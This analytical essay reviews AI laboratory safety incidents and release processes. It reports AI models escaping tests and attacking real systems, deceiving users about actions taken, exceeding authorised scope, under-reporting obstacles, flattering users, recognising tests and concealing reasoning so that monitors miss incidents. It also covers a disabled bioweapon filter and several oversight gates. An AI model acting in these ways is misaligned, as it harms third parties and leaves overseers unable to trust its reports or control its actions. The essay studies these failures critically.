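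The second search gives better assurance, but it was tested on only four known incidents. It found all four, which is consistent with a miss rate as high as 53%, as with CrowdStrike's four earlier rules. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search. It could learn more by planting artificial incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

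### Audits that gave no warning

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. Anthropic says these audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that in the four incidents. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the permitted limits. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap, since none used field 21.

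The audits now include such an exercise. Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, so the exercise can detect the known problem. Two newer models took such actions in about 30% of attempts, but only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so how they would behave outside a simulation is less certain.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it also blamed misalignment, in the form of recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that the systems it is attacking are real. The company conceded that in July it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

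The new diagnosis affects which remedies are enough. Proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents whichever explanation is right, but a reckless model could do harm wherever another safeguard fails. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which didn't become more common during training runs. This suggests the training environments weren't directly rewarding it, which is some evidence against blaming flawed environments.

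A model's biased reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss an incident. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic says its live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. The auto mode classifier, which never sees the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents.

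### Eleven months without a biological filter

Another of Anthropic's safeguards was less complete than the company believed. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that the company disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

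A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the classifiers' blocking and logging. As a result, flagged conversations never reached a reviewer, and the setting left no evidence of its own use. The bypass rate for this traffic was 100%, so the classifiers' detection rate made no difference.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the gap was still open, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the change concerns weapons that are not novel.

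To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers.
- 62 came from other work.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as harmless uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

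That is probably right, but the sample was small where it mattered most. The Risk Report acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's questions would have looked like red-teaming. By the rule of three, finding 30 harmless conversations is consistent with up to 10% of the 378, or about 38, being concerning. The result also depends on Sonnet 5's miss rate, which Anthropic could measure by adding conversations known to be dangerous.

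Anthropic also concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that it has other, similar undiscovered gaps. This inference is sensible, because the filter was off for eleven months without anyone noticing.

### What Anthropic changed

After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test or use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain practices:

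- Confirm before every evaluation that the environment is isolated.
- Let the model look for ways out under close supervision, without internet access, before the real test.
- Make sure that the task has a solution.
- State which systems and actions are off limits.
- Monitor the test live and stop it if the model goes beyond its limits.

The most direct remedy is to test the isolation rather than assume it is configured correctly. The test would also be easy to automate, so that an evaluation can't start until the test passes and partners under time pressure can't skip it.

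Telling a model its limits is probably less dependable. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points shortly before harmful actions and added a reminder of what was off limits. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. A limit stated at the outset might work better than a reminder to a model already heading toward a harmful action, but partners shouldn't rely on it alone.

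Checking that the task had a solution would not have been enough to prevent the January incident. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its task impossible partway through, tried to quit eight times without success, and then looked for another way to finish. A working way to quit might have prevented the incident.

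### Criticism from outside

US Representative Greg Casar had written to Anthropic about the incidents in August and called its reply insufficient. In his second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions. He asked whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week later. Casar also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

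The way each fault came to light gives his last point some support:

| Fault | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking by Mythos Preview | Its own observation during training |
| First three cybersecurity incidents | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth cybersecurity incident | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Contractors using models, including Mythos Preview, without permission | A tip from outside, according to The Next Web |

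Anthropic caught the training fault itself, in an area where it had been building monitoring tools for several model generations. It found the other three only after outside prompting. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a company should check most carefully where it expects to find nothing.

Other critics object to how Anthropic described the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about Anthropic's statement to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Blaming only the configuration makes the remedy look simpler than it is. Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, though, and Anthropic later corrected this one in public.

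Anthropic also had Claude review part of the Risk Report before publication. According to The Next Web, Claude took 24 minutes and found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report without doing so. Readers benefit from seeing the criticism, but the review came too late to do much to improve the report.

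METR's investigation of the incidents should provide a more independent check. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they would have ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026.

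METR has published two other assessments of Anthropic that are easy to mistake for that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was at least able to disclose this, so readers know how much of the reasoning they can't check.

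## Release tests at AI laboratories under deadline pressure

By the time a laboratory decides whether to release a trained model, it has usually planned a launch, and a competitor may be about to launch something better. Every extra week of testing therefore puts pressure on the people making the decision.

### From trained model to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company applied to new versions of the models in ChatGPT:

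1. Automated evaluations put fixed sets of questions to the model, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, to estimate how useful it will be.
2. Expert testers spend time talking to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations measure, for example, whether a malicious user could get harmful help. For the most advanced models, they also cover cyberattacks and biological weapons.
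4. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new model, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.

People then weigh the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar arrangements elsewhere. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils, and Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

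### What a week of delay costs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the cost of a week's delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that tighter security in the company's research had caused "great cost and delays", but gives no total.

Most of the cost of delaying a release can come from losing customers to a competitor. Suppose a laboratory earns $1 billion a week and a new model would raise that by 3%. Releasing the model a week late would lose $30 million. If customers who spend $5 million a week switched to a rival during that week and stayed away for a year, the laboratory would lose another $260 million.

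If a model has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, and an extra week of testing catches 80% of such faults, the laboratory gains from the test only if a fault would cost it more than $750 million. If the delay also loses customers, the fault would have to cost over $7 billion. The same test can therefore look sensible in a quiet month and too expensive when a rival is close, although the risk to the public hasn't changed.

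### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model in training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

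| Check | What it showed before release |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good results, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but released it because users had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to follow the automated evaluations and A/B tests instead of the testers (Willison, 2025).

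The testers' warning was vaguer than it looks in hindsight. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and if testers had complained about all of them, ignoring one more complaint would have been understandable. A laboratory could measure how well such doubts predict problems by recording each tester's verdict before a release and comparing it with what happened after it.

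The A/B test deserved less trust than it got because, like the training, it relied on users' approval, and people often approve of flattery. Suppose one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and 90% of those do well with users, compared with 60% of the others. An update that does well then has a 14% chance of being sycophantic, up from 10% before the test. So a good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about flattery. Testing more users would not have helped, because it would have measured approval more precisely without removing the bias toward flattery.

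OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. The evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for behaviour such as deception mainly tracked progress.

### Four days from release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from users' feedback and its monitoring. That night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

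According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of them over the weekend, about 5 million would have been exposed. But a slower rollout would have helped only if the company had checked for signs of flattery as well as user approval.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. It disclosed them in its second account, on 2 May. Readers of the first account would have concluded that OpenAI needed to change how it trained its models, but the second showed that it also needed to change how it decided on releases.

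OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to explain known limitations in future.

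The promise gave the testers' doubts more weight, but the people weighing them would still face the same deadlines.

### "As quickly as possible"

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report that DT Next republished. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

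The Times had seen the messages, but the two employees spoke anonymously, and executives may have had reasons the article doesn't give. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took security reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He also said OpenAI had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

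OpenAI's account supports the employees on one point. In August, the company wrote that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work.

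This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. A two-week pause loses about as much computing time as ten weeks of monitoring would use. The comparison is rough, because idle computers can do other work and better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. But it suggests that monitoring the tests earlier could have been worthwhile even for a company in a hurry.

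David Robinson made a broader criticism when he resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped write the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. In an essay for the Atlantic, quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that as the company "sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he thinks necessary. He objected to its reliance on "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company keeps models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

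Robinson's former job makes him a well-informed critic, but he had just resigned when he wrote the essay, so it isn't a neutral assessment. Whether trial and error is acceptable depends on how easily the company can undo the damage. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, although that didn't undo bad advice people had already followed. It could not undo an attack on another company, which happened before release, so user feedback would have come too late to prevent it.

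### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model was due in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

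According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If a model stops to ask at every obstacle, its users may start approving its requests by reflex, as they do with permission prompts.

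In this case the gate stopped a planned launch, and the setback to OpenAI was limited. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October the earlier model would have come out. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the base model for later versions, which would save much of the work. It doesn't seem to have published a figure for lost sales.

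Other circumstances made the decision to cancel easier. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new product to sell. The Hugging Face attack had also made another failure more damaging, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt the company's development of ChatGPT. But thezvi noted that the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as a normal part of business. The case shows that a laboratory can give up a launch date for safety, but OpenAI might have decided differently if its current model had been a year old and losing customers.

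It is also unclear how fully GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the problem. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1.

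Retesting a model that failed a gate has the same weakness as rerunning a failed software test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each time. If a laboratory revises it twice without fixing the underlying fault, and tests the original and both revisions, there is a 49% chance that at least one version passes. Training on the behaviour the test measures could raise that chance further without making the model safer elsewhere. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a good result less convincing.

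### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic openly relaxed a safety gate. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

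Invented numbers can illustrate the case for such a condition. Suppose a month's pause saves each of two laboratories $300 million in expected damage from accidents, but costs it $500 million if its rival keeps working and $100 million if the rival pauses too. Each laboratory then gains from pausing only if the other also pauses. A laboratory that stops alone loses customers, and the public still faces the risk from its rival.

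The case against making the obligation depend on a "significant lead" is that it disappears when competition is fiercest, which is when laboratories are most tempted to cut corners. The term is also vague, and a company under pressure can easily persuade itself that its lead is too small. The publication Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in 2026, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. In November, a spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic was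 not obliged to pause, however, so customers and governments can't plan around these decisions as they could around a pledge.

A company that openly drops a pledge probably does less harm than one that keeps it on paper and ignores it, because outsiders who know the pledge is gone can take more care themselves. In the earlier release example, review did more good than harm if it stopped at least 40% of faulty changes. If governments and customers relax as much as the testers did in that example, a pledge to pause is worth having only if the company would honour it at least 40% of the time.

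But we don't know how often Anthropic would have honoured its pledge, and dropping a promise that a company would have kept is a loss. A written rule also helps employees who raise concerns. The two who did so at OpenAI would have had a stronger case if they could have cited a public promise not to run tests without monitoring.

The new policy relies partly on published Risk Reports, which can alert outsiders only to gaps that Anthropic knows about. In the first report, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms where the biological filter was off.

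### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has meanwhile proposed a more demanding gate, the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Ordinary tests stop work only if someone finds a problem, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the work is safe enough to continue.

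OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1, says OpenAI should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's internal use or release.

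The proposed process, as 卜淑情 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, works like this:

1. The training team explains how it will keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders responsible for research, safety and science review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
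4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert during training in time, the run pauses automatically.

The senior leader in charge of a run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews, and so has more to lose personally by approving a bad one.

The dissent could be the most useful step, but only if it is independent. An employee who reads the team's reassuring argument first is in the same position as the second nurse who hears the expected dose, so it would be better to assess the risk before reading the case. The vetoes have a similar limit, because three leaders who rely on the same document may miss the same faults. The automatic pause helps when nobody is watching, though a tired employee can acknowledge an alert without investigating it. OpenAI could plant false alerts and weak safety cases to see how many its staff catch.

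In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow releases. It also wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear when that review is compulsory.

When a model in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It is harder to stop a run before anything has gone wrong, when the only reason is a weak safety case. Late in November, Axios reported that employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release, and that some feared their leaders would put profit first. Its sources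 also said that some models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations, which would undermine a safety case that depends on reading that reasoning.

By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for shared standards requiring every company to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed set levels of ability. OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not tell whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A shared rule would reduce that disadvantage, but only if each laboratory can check that its rivals comply. OpenAI suggested basing the levels on a combination of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders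 can't verify OpenAI's published figures.
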